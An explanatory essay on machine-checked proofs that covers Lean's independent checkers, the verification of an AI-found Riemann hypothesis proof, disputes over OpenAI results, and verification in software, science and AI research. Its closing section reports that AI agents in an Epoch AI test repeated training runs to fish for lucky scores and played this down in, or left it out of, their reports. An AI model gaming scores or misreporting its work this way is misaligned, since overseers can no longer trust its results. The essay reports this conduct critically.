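A second checker protects well against accidents, since two programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug. It protects less well against someone looking for an invalid proof that both will accept. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the strictest checks for them. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked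 it to.

Breitner himself responded by building con-leche. Claude wrote the program under his supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But a bug in the kernel would do harm only if it had also let through a mistake in the proof about con-leche.

Lean now comes with four checkers besides its official kernel. They differ in which faults could still get past them:

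| Checker | How it was made | Faults that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The original, in C++ | Programming mistakes, like the one in July |
| lean4lean | In Lean, closely following the original | Mistakes copied from the original, including the one in July |
| nanoda | Separately, in Rust | Programming mistakes of its own |
| con-leche | In Lean, with a proof of consistency | Faults in the software that compiles and runs Lean programs |
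| con-ron | Translated from con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method | Faults in the software that compiles and runs Rust programs |

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The new checkers had their biggest test in November. When Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, he published only the Lean code and a four-page note. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) and no comments.

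The note sketches the strategy, which adapts a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related result, with curves over finite number systems in place of the ordinary whole numbers. Part of Stepanov's method has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for replacing that part.

Referees could not realistically have checked the prose version, which was more than 800 times as long as the paper that had occupied Hales's referees for years. Even much shorter proofs can be too difficult for careful readers to check. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added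 a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to judge a claim that a computer has checked a proof. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), set out four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered each question when they certified the Riemann proof on 21 November.

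**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** It is easy to get this wrong. Buzzard shows a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which takes complex numbers as inputs. Its formal version says, in ordinary notation:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

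The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have always left out of the hypothesis. The number 1 needs a special mention because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has none at 1. Alpöge did not write this statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted it there, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to suit the proof.

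**Does the code compile?** Compiling means running all the code through Lean to check for errors. Projects of this size need powerful computers. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because unfamiliar code can delete files. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the first, also confirmed that its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one.

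Successful compilation does not prove that the theorem is true. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean extracted pieces of text. It affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so the remaining checks were needed.

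**Does the code prove that statement?** A dishonest or confused author could give the name "zeta function" to a different function that made the hypothesis trivial, and the final line of the code would look the same. To rule this out, members of the community stated the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib. Two programs compared this statement and its underlying definitions with what Alpöge's code had proved, and both found that they matched. Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the proof and found only the three standard ones, so there was no hidden `sorry`.

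To test whether the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the community exported it to a file that contained only definitions and proof terms. The file could not run code, so it could not interfere with the programs checking it. Nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. Con-leche's result was especially valuable because con-leche comes with a proof that covers faults in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes. Some older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not process the file because they did not support one kind of definition it used, but no checker found an error.

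The community seems to have declared "full confidence" slightly before its last check was complete. The announcement also listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier reported that this run was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for the full comparison, which included it. The gap in the checking was small, because the official kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files in a separate run two days earlier.

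Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche. Sutherland also used Claude to run his checks, as did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who explains this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In these checks Claude only started the programs, so the verdict does not depend on its opinion of its own work. Anyone can download the exported proof and run the same programs without Claude. Nanoda, which Claude did not write, gave the same answer.

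Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through the official kernel, a stricter variant of that kernel and the four other checkers. After five hours, all six had accepted it.

People have also begun to work through the argument. By 22 November Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those proofs.

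## What must people still judge after a proof has been machine-checked?

When Lean accepts a proof, two matters remain for people to judge: whether the formal statement asks the question that mathematicians had in mind, and whether the answer matters. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, distinguish three layers of verification:

- **Derivational validity:** every step of the proof follows the rules. A kernel checks this.
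- **Representational fidelity:** the formal statement, together with the definitions it rests on, means the same as the informal question. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language has to judge this.
- **Epistemic significance:** the result is new and important, and its authors have described it fairly. Referees and the wider field judge this, sometimes over many years.

When referees checked a proof line by line, they also partly checked the theorem's statement. They had to understand the objects in the proof to follow it, so they would often notice if something in the statement was odd. When a computer checks the lines instead, somebody has to check the statement separately.

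### A misplaced constant in the Kepler proof

Careful people can get the second layer wrong, as Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture shows. To avoid working with limits, the project considered the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r and made an allowance for effects at the edge:

density ≤ π/√18 + c/r

Here π/√18 is the density of the greengrocer's pyramid. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 observation by Scharf that the formula was meant to have a single constant c for all packings, whereas Hales had let c depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in word order:

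- **Intended:** there is a c such that, for every packing and every r, the bound holds.
- **Proved:** for every packing there is a c such that, for every r, the bound holds.

Such a change can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, it is true that for every whole number there is a larger one, but false that some whole number is larger than all the others. In this case the change did little harm. For any one packing, c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, whatever the value of c, so the density still cannot exceed π/√18 in the limit, which is the traditional form of Kepler's conjecture. The weaker version only lacks the guarantee that the bound takes hold equally quickly for all packings. The proof assistants used in Hales's project could not have flagged the difference, because both versions are legitimate statements and the proof was valid for the version it accompanied.

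Collections of test problems for AI contain worse mistakes. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 梦晨 (2026) mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, even though all of the faulty items had passed machine checking. The findings included false statements, unsound axioms and vacuous theorems, which are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is vacuous because there are no such primes.

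### Could another proof settle what a statement means?

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. They thought people could never come to trust formal proofs about computer programs this way, because nobody would want to read them. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof relates formal objects to each other, so it can show that a program meets a formal specification, but not that a physical machine running the program will behave as specified.

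Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematics. Here the thing outside the formal system is a question as mathematicians understand it from papers, seminars and examples. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Someone writes a formal statement S to express an informal question Q.
2. A computer can only compare S with another formal statement, so somebody has to write a second formal version of Q, called S′.
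3. The computer may prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this leaves open whether S′ means Q.
4. Writing a third version raises the same question again. The process ends only when someone judges, without a formal proof, that a formal statement means what it should.

This shows that some judgement must remain, but it may be small and easy. If a statement uses only definitions from a shared library, a reader may have just a line or two to assess. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was a single sentence already in Mathlib. Widespread use also tests a definition. If Mathlib defined the zeta function wrongly, people would probably find that they couldn't prove some familiar facts about it.

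The third step can therefore be useful even though it does not end the process. If an author defines prime numbers in an unusual way, a machine-checked proof that this definition agrees with the library's would let readers rely on a definition many people have already examined.

Lean's benchmark lean-eval largely follows this principle. Its organisers want problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of additions, and they review each problem before using it. A program called Comparator then checks the solutions. Another project, a library called Tau Ceti, is meant to provide more shared definitions. AI systems write all its code, but people direct and review the plans.

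Kallel and El Louadi accept part of this reply, since they recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. But they also claim that no machine could take over the second layer even in principle. This doesn't follow from their argument, which rules out a formal proof that S means Q but not a machine that makes the same sort of informal judgement as a person. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, describe one attempt at such a machine, a trained model named FormalAlign that scores how well a formal statement matches its informal source. They say its scores may save reviewers work but do not establish that the statement and its source mean the same thing. A person's reading doesn't establish this with certainty either, so the choice between person and machine should depend on which makes fewer mistakes.

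### OpenAI's unit-distance result

Two releases by OpenAI in 2026 divided the work between people and computers in different ways. The first concerned Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is positive but shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

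On the same day, nine mathematicians published their own account of the proof, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the model generalised Erdős's grid. Points in a square grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Erdős kept to this number system and let the grid grow, whereas the model kept the points within a fixed bound and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. In the mathematicians' worked example, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

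The mathematicians simplified the proof as well as checking it. Will Sawin noticed that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier work, and Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the AI's paper had not properly cited some of it. Victor Wang thought that checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fitted into a few pages and needed only graduate-level number theory. He suspected that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof.

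The checking took longer than the shared publication date suggests. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had privately asked mathematicians to verify the proof. Their paper cites a source accessed on 9 May, which suggests that work had begun at least eleven days before the announcement. Formal checking came afterwards, when plby published a Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*.

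### Ten results with Lean proofs

On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, this time with Lean proofs from the start. They ranged from the packing of spheres to the security of lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments for roughly $2,000 at the company's usual prices. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. The manuscripts total 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

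Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of the Lean code a person would have to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, but OpenAI had put the statements in separate files totalling 55.6 kilobytes. Someone who trusted the kernel would therefore need to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code.

The remaining part was harder to read than its size suggests. The statement files contained 38 theorems and 218 definitions of their own, and a reader would have to compare each definition with the usual meaning of the term. The number varied widely between results:

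| Result | Definitions in the statement file |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

The closest vector problem is to find the point of a lattice (a regular grid in many dimensions) nearest to a given point. OpenAI's result is that even an approximate answer is hard to compute. The file states this using its own definitions of Turing machines (idealised computers) and NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check). If those definitions were wrong, the theorem could be valid but have no bearing on cryptography.

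OpenAI's records marked the whole collection "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human expert had checked the statements, though they concede that someone may have read them without recording it. They think this explains why mathematicians quickly accepted the May result, while one of the August results was still disputed four weeks later.

Two releases are too few to show this, and they differed in other ways. In May OpenAI had a single short proof and recruited experts in advance. Another August result, that a non-sofic group exists, also fared much better than the disputed one. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if, roughly, rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes.

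Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls reading a draft on the day of OpenAI's announcement and finding that his own work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part. Within days he explained the new ideas on a public forum, and he and Kun soon wrote a paper developing them. So experts can absorb an AI's result quickly without being recruited. It probably helped that an expert already knew the main technique and that the formal statement was short.

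Thom's complaint was about the third layer. OpenAI's announcement had said that the problems had seen "no progress" for at least a decade, although the proof depended on a paper that he and Kun had published in 2019. After he objected, OpenAI changed the wording to no progress "on the main result". Thom also asked whether the model had learned from his own conversations with ChatGPT about these techniques. An OpenAI researcher denied it, but Thom considered the denial misleading because it included no explanation or evidence. Lean could not have helped with either issue, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who deserves credit for it.

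### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The disputed result concerned a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. From any group, mathematicians can construct an algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups often produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra of a countable group determines the group completely if the group has two properties:

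- **Infinite conjugacy classes (ICC):** the group is infinite, and for every element g except the identity, there are infinitely many different elements of the form hgh⁻¹, where h is in the group.
- **Kazhdan's property (T):** roughly, if the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions, and almost fixes some direction, then it fixes some direction exactly.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's model constructed different groups with the same algebra. Each group combines a commutative group D with another group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, but not on how those points add together. The model changed the addition without changing how H moves the points. The groups are different because one has elements that first return to the identity after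 four repetitions, while another has no such elements.

Within a day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique. Nielsen claimed to have traced the argument through all 37,000 lines of Lean code and found that one of the groups had neither property. According to 梦晨, Nielsen objected that the lemmas meant to establish the ICC property dealt with a transformed version of the group instead of the group itself. Nielsen supported the objection with Lean code that also compiled.

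Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI then rebutted the critique, and that commentators found an apparent mistake in its group theory. People also questioned whether Nielsen's stated institution existed beyond a website and whether a machine had written the text. Some participants asked language models which side was right. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no specialist had publicly reported reading the 223 lines that state the theorem by the end of August.

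Readers can see a weakness in Nielsen's objection without knowing any group theory. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's formal statement explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted a proof that groups satisfying the whole statement exist. A lemma about the wrong object would not have fitted into the proof, and the kernel would have rejected the result. The groups in the code might differ from those in the manuscript, but any groups that satisfy the statement refute the conjecture.

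Nielsen's own Lean code does not settle the dispute either. Two valid Lean proofs about the same groups, using the same definitions, cannot contradict each other unless Lean itself is inconsistent. So unless the checkers had a bug, a serious mistake could only be in the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi say that an auditor could not resolve this dispute by reading the statement alone, but if their description of the statement is accurate, the statement is the part an auditor should read.

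They do identify one definition that deserves attention. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. A group could conceivably pass this test but fail on a space in a higher universe. This cannot happen for a countable group. The direction that the group almost fixes, together with all the directions to which the group moves it, spans a space that needs only countably many coordinates, and the lowest universe already contains a copy of every such space. The restriction is therefore harmless here, but someone who knew the subject had to ask about it, and someone had to work out the answer.

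The case against the conjecture also no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou found another counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. His construction keeps D and H the same and changes only how H acts on D. He checked the argument himself, used Lean for selected parts and had a colleague read the manuscript carefully. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi had counted at least three independent counterexamples, all generated by machines.

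*Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists the conjecture as disproved. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) linked on the social network Mastodon to the seventeenth version of Nielsen's critique, which still maintained that the conjecture was open. As of December 2026, the evidence strongly favours the disproof.

### Tao's five stages

A correct answer to the right question may still leave mathematicians none the wiser. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

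1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. The mathematical community digests and accepts it, and people start to use its ideas in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, in its most natural form and often with a better proof than the first one.

AI has already accelerated the first two stages, and Tao expects it to improve at the third. He thinks the last two will remain slow because they depend on many people's attention and agreement, which authors and their tools cannot supply. This could lead to what he calls "proof abundance", in which correct proofs accumulate faster than anyone can digest them. Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the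 proof, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.

Only the second stage is needed to establish that a result is true, provided it covers the formal statement as well as the derivation. The later stages mainly help people understand the result. They can also provide evidence that it is true, because people who explain or use a theorem may notice that its statement doesn't mean what was intended or that it conflicts with a known result. But this evidence adds little once several programs have checked the proof and experts have checked a short formal statement.

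A result can be easy to verify and still hard to understand. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A short calculation confirms the counterexample, but it does not explain why such polynomials exist or how one might have looked for them.

Better writing by AI may not solve this. Tao complains that AI often explains trivial steps at length in its proofs and rushes the interesting ones. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. In a human-written proof, readers can tell from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma which parts the author found difficult, and so where to slow down. If an AI smooths these away, the proof may be hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

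Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Alpöge released it, but other mathematicians could rely on the theorem in their own proofs once the checks were finished.

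Mathematicians would need to understand the proof to use its methods on other problems. The unit-distance result shows how quickly this can happen. People had understood its proof before most of the world heard about it, and by August OpenAI could list five later papers that built on it. One of them showed that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers. Bloom, a co-author of that paper, had considered in May whether the unit-distance proof taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry, and gave a qualified yes. Bloom thought it showed that number theory had more to offer the subject than people had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

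## How far does automatic checking reach outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, automatic checking can settle a question whenever a computer can produce the outcome that people care about, as in games, many algorithms and some important properties of software. In the laboratory sciences and medicine, a computer can score ideas and discard the weakest, but it cannot show that the best one works.

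How useful a check is depends on its cost, how long it takes and how closely its result tracks what people want to know. The table lists eight fields in rough order, starting with the cheapest and quickest checks. The times and costs are typical ranges, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Field | Check | Time and cost | How closely it tracks what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A kernel checks every step | Seconds to hours of computing | Exactly, if the formal statement is right |
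| Games | The rules decide who wins | Seconds to hours of computing | Exactly, if winning is the aim |
| Algorithms | A computer runs the program and scores it | Seconds to days of computing | Closely, if the test problems resemble real ones |
| Software | Tests, or a proof about the code | Minutes to weeks, mostly of computing | Closely for the properties specified, but not for others |
| AI research | Researchers train a model and measure it | Hours to weeks, often costing thousands of dollars | Partly, since a better score may be luck or an old idea |
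| Materials | A laboratory makes a sample and measures it | Days to months | Closely for the measured property, less so for durability or price |
| Biology | A laboratory experiments on cells or animals | Weeks to years | Closely for that cell or animal, often poorly for people |
| Medicine | Doctors run a trial in patients | Years, often costing millions of dollars | Closely, if the trial measures what matters to patients |

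In mathematics and games, the easiest check to run is also the most reliable, but in medicine people have to choose between ease and reliability. A computer can score a huge number of molecules overnight, but only a slow and expensive trial can show whether one of them helps patients live longer.

A field can become easier to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of the theorem took months to verify in the 1990s. Now that a Lean version exists, anyone with a large enough computer can recheck it. Software has also begun to get easier to check.

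### AlphaEvolve and the best-scoring catalyst

AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. Its user writes the problem as code and supplies a way to score solutions. The search then repeats a cycle that Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) compares to breeding:

1. Language models write many candidate programs.
2. A computer runs each program and calculates its score.
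3. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs with the highest scores.
4. The models alter these programs to produce the next generation.

The search can run without anyone inspecting the candidates. But Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that a human expert must define a clear measure of success before it can start.

Matrix multiplication suits this method well. Matrices are grids of numbers, and the obvious way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. A computer can confirm that the method is correct by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. The score is the number of multiplications, which can be counted without any judgement.

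AlphaEvolve cannot run chemical reactions, so to search for a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction), it would have to score candidates with a simulation. Someone would still have to make and measure a promising catalyst in a laboratory, so Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's top scorers in fields such as materials as leads.

Choosing the highest score makes the simulation's errors matter more. Suppose a candidate's score s is its true quality q plus a random error e, all measured relative to the average candidate. If q and e are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σ_q² and σ_e², the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

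E[q | s] = s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, half of any candidate's apparent advantage is, on average, error. The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, of which 1.6 are real; for the best of a million, the figures are about 4.9 and 2.4. The larger search finds a better catalyst but also overestimates its quality by more. A real search may do worse, because it can concentrate on the kinds of molecule that the simulation consistently overrates.

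### Proving that software cannot crash

Programmers usually check software by running it on examples. One method, fuzzing, runs a program on enormous numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. It finds many bugs but cannot show that none are left. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all.

A proof can cover every input at once. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code). Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that such work had previously required years of expert effort and that this project took a few weeks.

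The project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. Each test enters a library through a particular function, and the proofs cover 239 of these entry points. For each one, the formal statement is that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

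The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. If some input crashes a program, there is no valid proof that the program never crashes, so a failed proof attempt can lead to the bug. Claude patched the bugs it found, so some of the theorems are about the repaired code and do not protect people still running the old version.

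The theorems also don't cover programs that call a library in some other way or run several threads at once. They assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a chip design. Most personal computers use x86 chips and most phones use Arm chips, which run different compiled code. Even on a RISC-V chip, a manufacturing fault could make the hardware behave differently from the model.

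A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy the no-crash statement. Ruling this out requires proving that the program meets a fuller specification. OpenNET reports that Claude did this in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

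Other groups have since removed some of these limits. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86 chips, which are much harder to model than RISC-V. Like Claude's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the code behind the messaging service Signal has several security properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read their old messages. The proofs apply to unmodified code for Arm chips. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but these depend on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, which describe the chip and define what it means for Signal to be secure. That is only 0.4 per cent of the total,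 but far more than the single sentence that states the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians can often take a statement from a shared library, but most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of Anthropic's software packages into Lean and found enough bugs for 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that the exercise did not show the code was correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification somebody has written. Their point holds even though they work for a company that sells verification services and so have an interest in saying that specifications need care.

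Knowing a program's intended behaviour matters most for logic bugs, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks a rule that its developers never wrote down. For example, a bank's website might show one customer another customer's statement. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. A person or an AI model first has to work out what the program was supposed to do.

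### Can a proof show that a physical system is safe?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to apply proofs to what AI systems do in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

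Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model describes how the pressure responds to each valve, and the specification sets an upper limit on the pressure. The proof can then cover every sequence of events the model allows, including ones no engineer thought of testing. But if the model leaves out corrosion, a pipe may burst at a pressure the specification permits.

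Andrew Dickson raised this objection later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, and that many of the dangers people worry about most involve things too complicated to model accurately. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists. Fetzer had made a similar point about computer programs in 1988.

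Supporters of the approach propose two ways to reduce the harm that a wrong model can do. A world model can include a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction, and the proof can cover all of them. The plant could also have a monitor that switches to a simple backup system if the pressure departs from what the model predicts. Both measures still require evidence about real plants to show how wide the range should be and whether the backup will work.

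Both sides accept that the proof is only as good as the world model, so they disagree about how often people can obtain a good enough model. The prospects are best for things that people designed. Chip makers build RISC-V chips to follow a written description, so a model based on that description should be close to the truth, but no such description exists for cells.

When a model has to be tested by experiment, proofs can make those experiments more valuable. After testing a model of how a robot arm moves, engineers could use it in proofs about thousands of control programs instead of testing every program in every situation. This saves work if the model is accurate in all the situations where the programs will run, but observations from other situations cannot guarantee that, as explained earlier.

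### Seven models of the cell against simple arithmetic

A simulator can also serve as a proxy, a cheap substitute for an experiment. Researchers test how good a substitute it is by comparing its predictions with measurements that were not used to build it. They also need to compare its predictions with those of a very simple method, since a complicated model is of little use if simple arithmetic predicts just as well.

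In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven AI models that predict how a cell will respond when scientists change the activity of particular genes. Five were foundation models, already trained on very large collections of cell data. If such models were accurate, biologists could try millions of gene combinations on a computer.

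The main test used data from an experiment in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

One simple method added up the effects of the two genes. If gene A raised the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and gene B raised it by 1, the method predicted that A and B together would raise it by 3. All seven AI models had larger errors than this method, even though it used no data on gene pairs.

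Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot reveal interactions, where the genes together do something that those effects would not suggest. Biologists often study pairs of genes to find interactions, but the AI models identified them no better than a method that predicted no change in the cell. In further tests on genes missing from the training data, none of the models consistently beat a prediction based on the average effect of other genes.

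In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) disputed the broader conclusion. They argued that common measures of error do not distinguish well between informative and uninformative predictions, and that AI models do better on measures that do. So researchers disagreed about both how good the simulators were and how to score them. Newer models may be better on any measure, but only fresh experiments could show it.

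### AI research as a middle case

Research on AI itself lies between software and the laboratory sciences. The experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can carry them out by itself. But they use expensive computing time, and someone has to judge whether a result is real and worth having.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test designed by the research group Epoch AI in which an AI agent tries to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method recently invented by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

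Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline. But the method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the legitimate part of the gain fell to 15 per cent. This part seems to have come from copying methods that were already available to the model. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

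The agents' own reports gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a high score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own at all. This is an extreme version of the problem with the best-scoring catalyst. If 20 runs are equally good, the best will on average score almost 1.9 standard deviations too high by luck alone. People still had to work out what the scores meant, even though a computer had calculated them all correctly.

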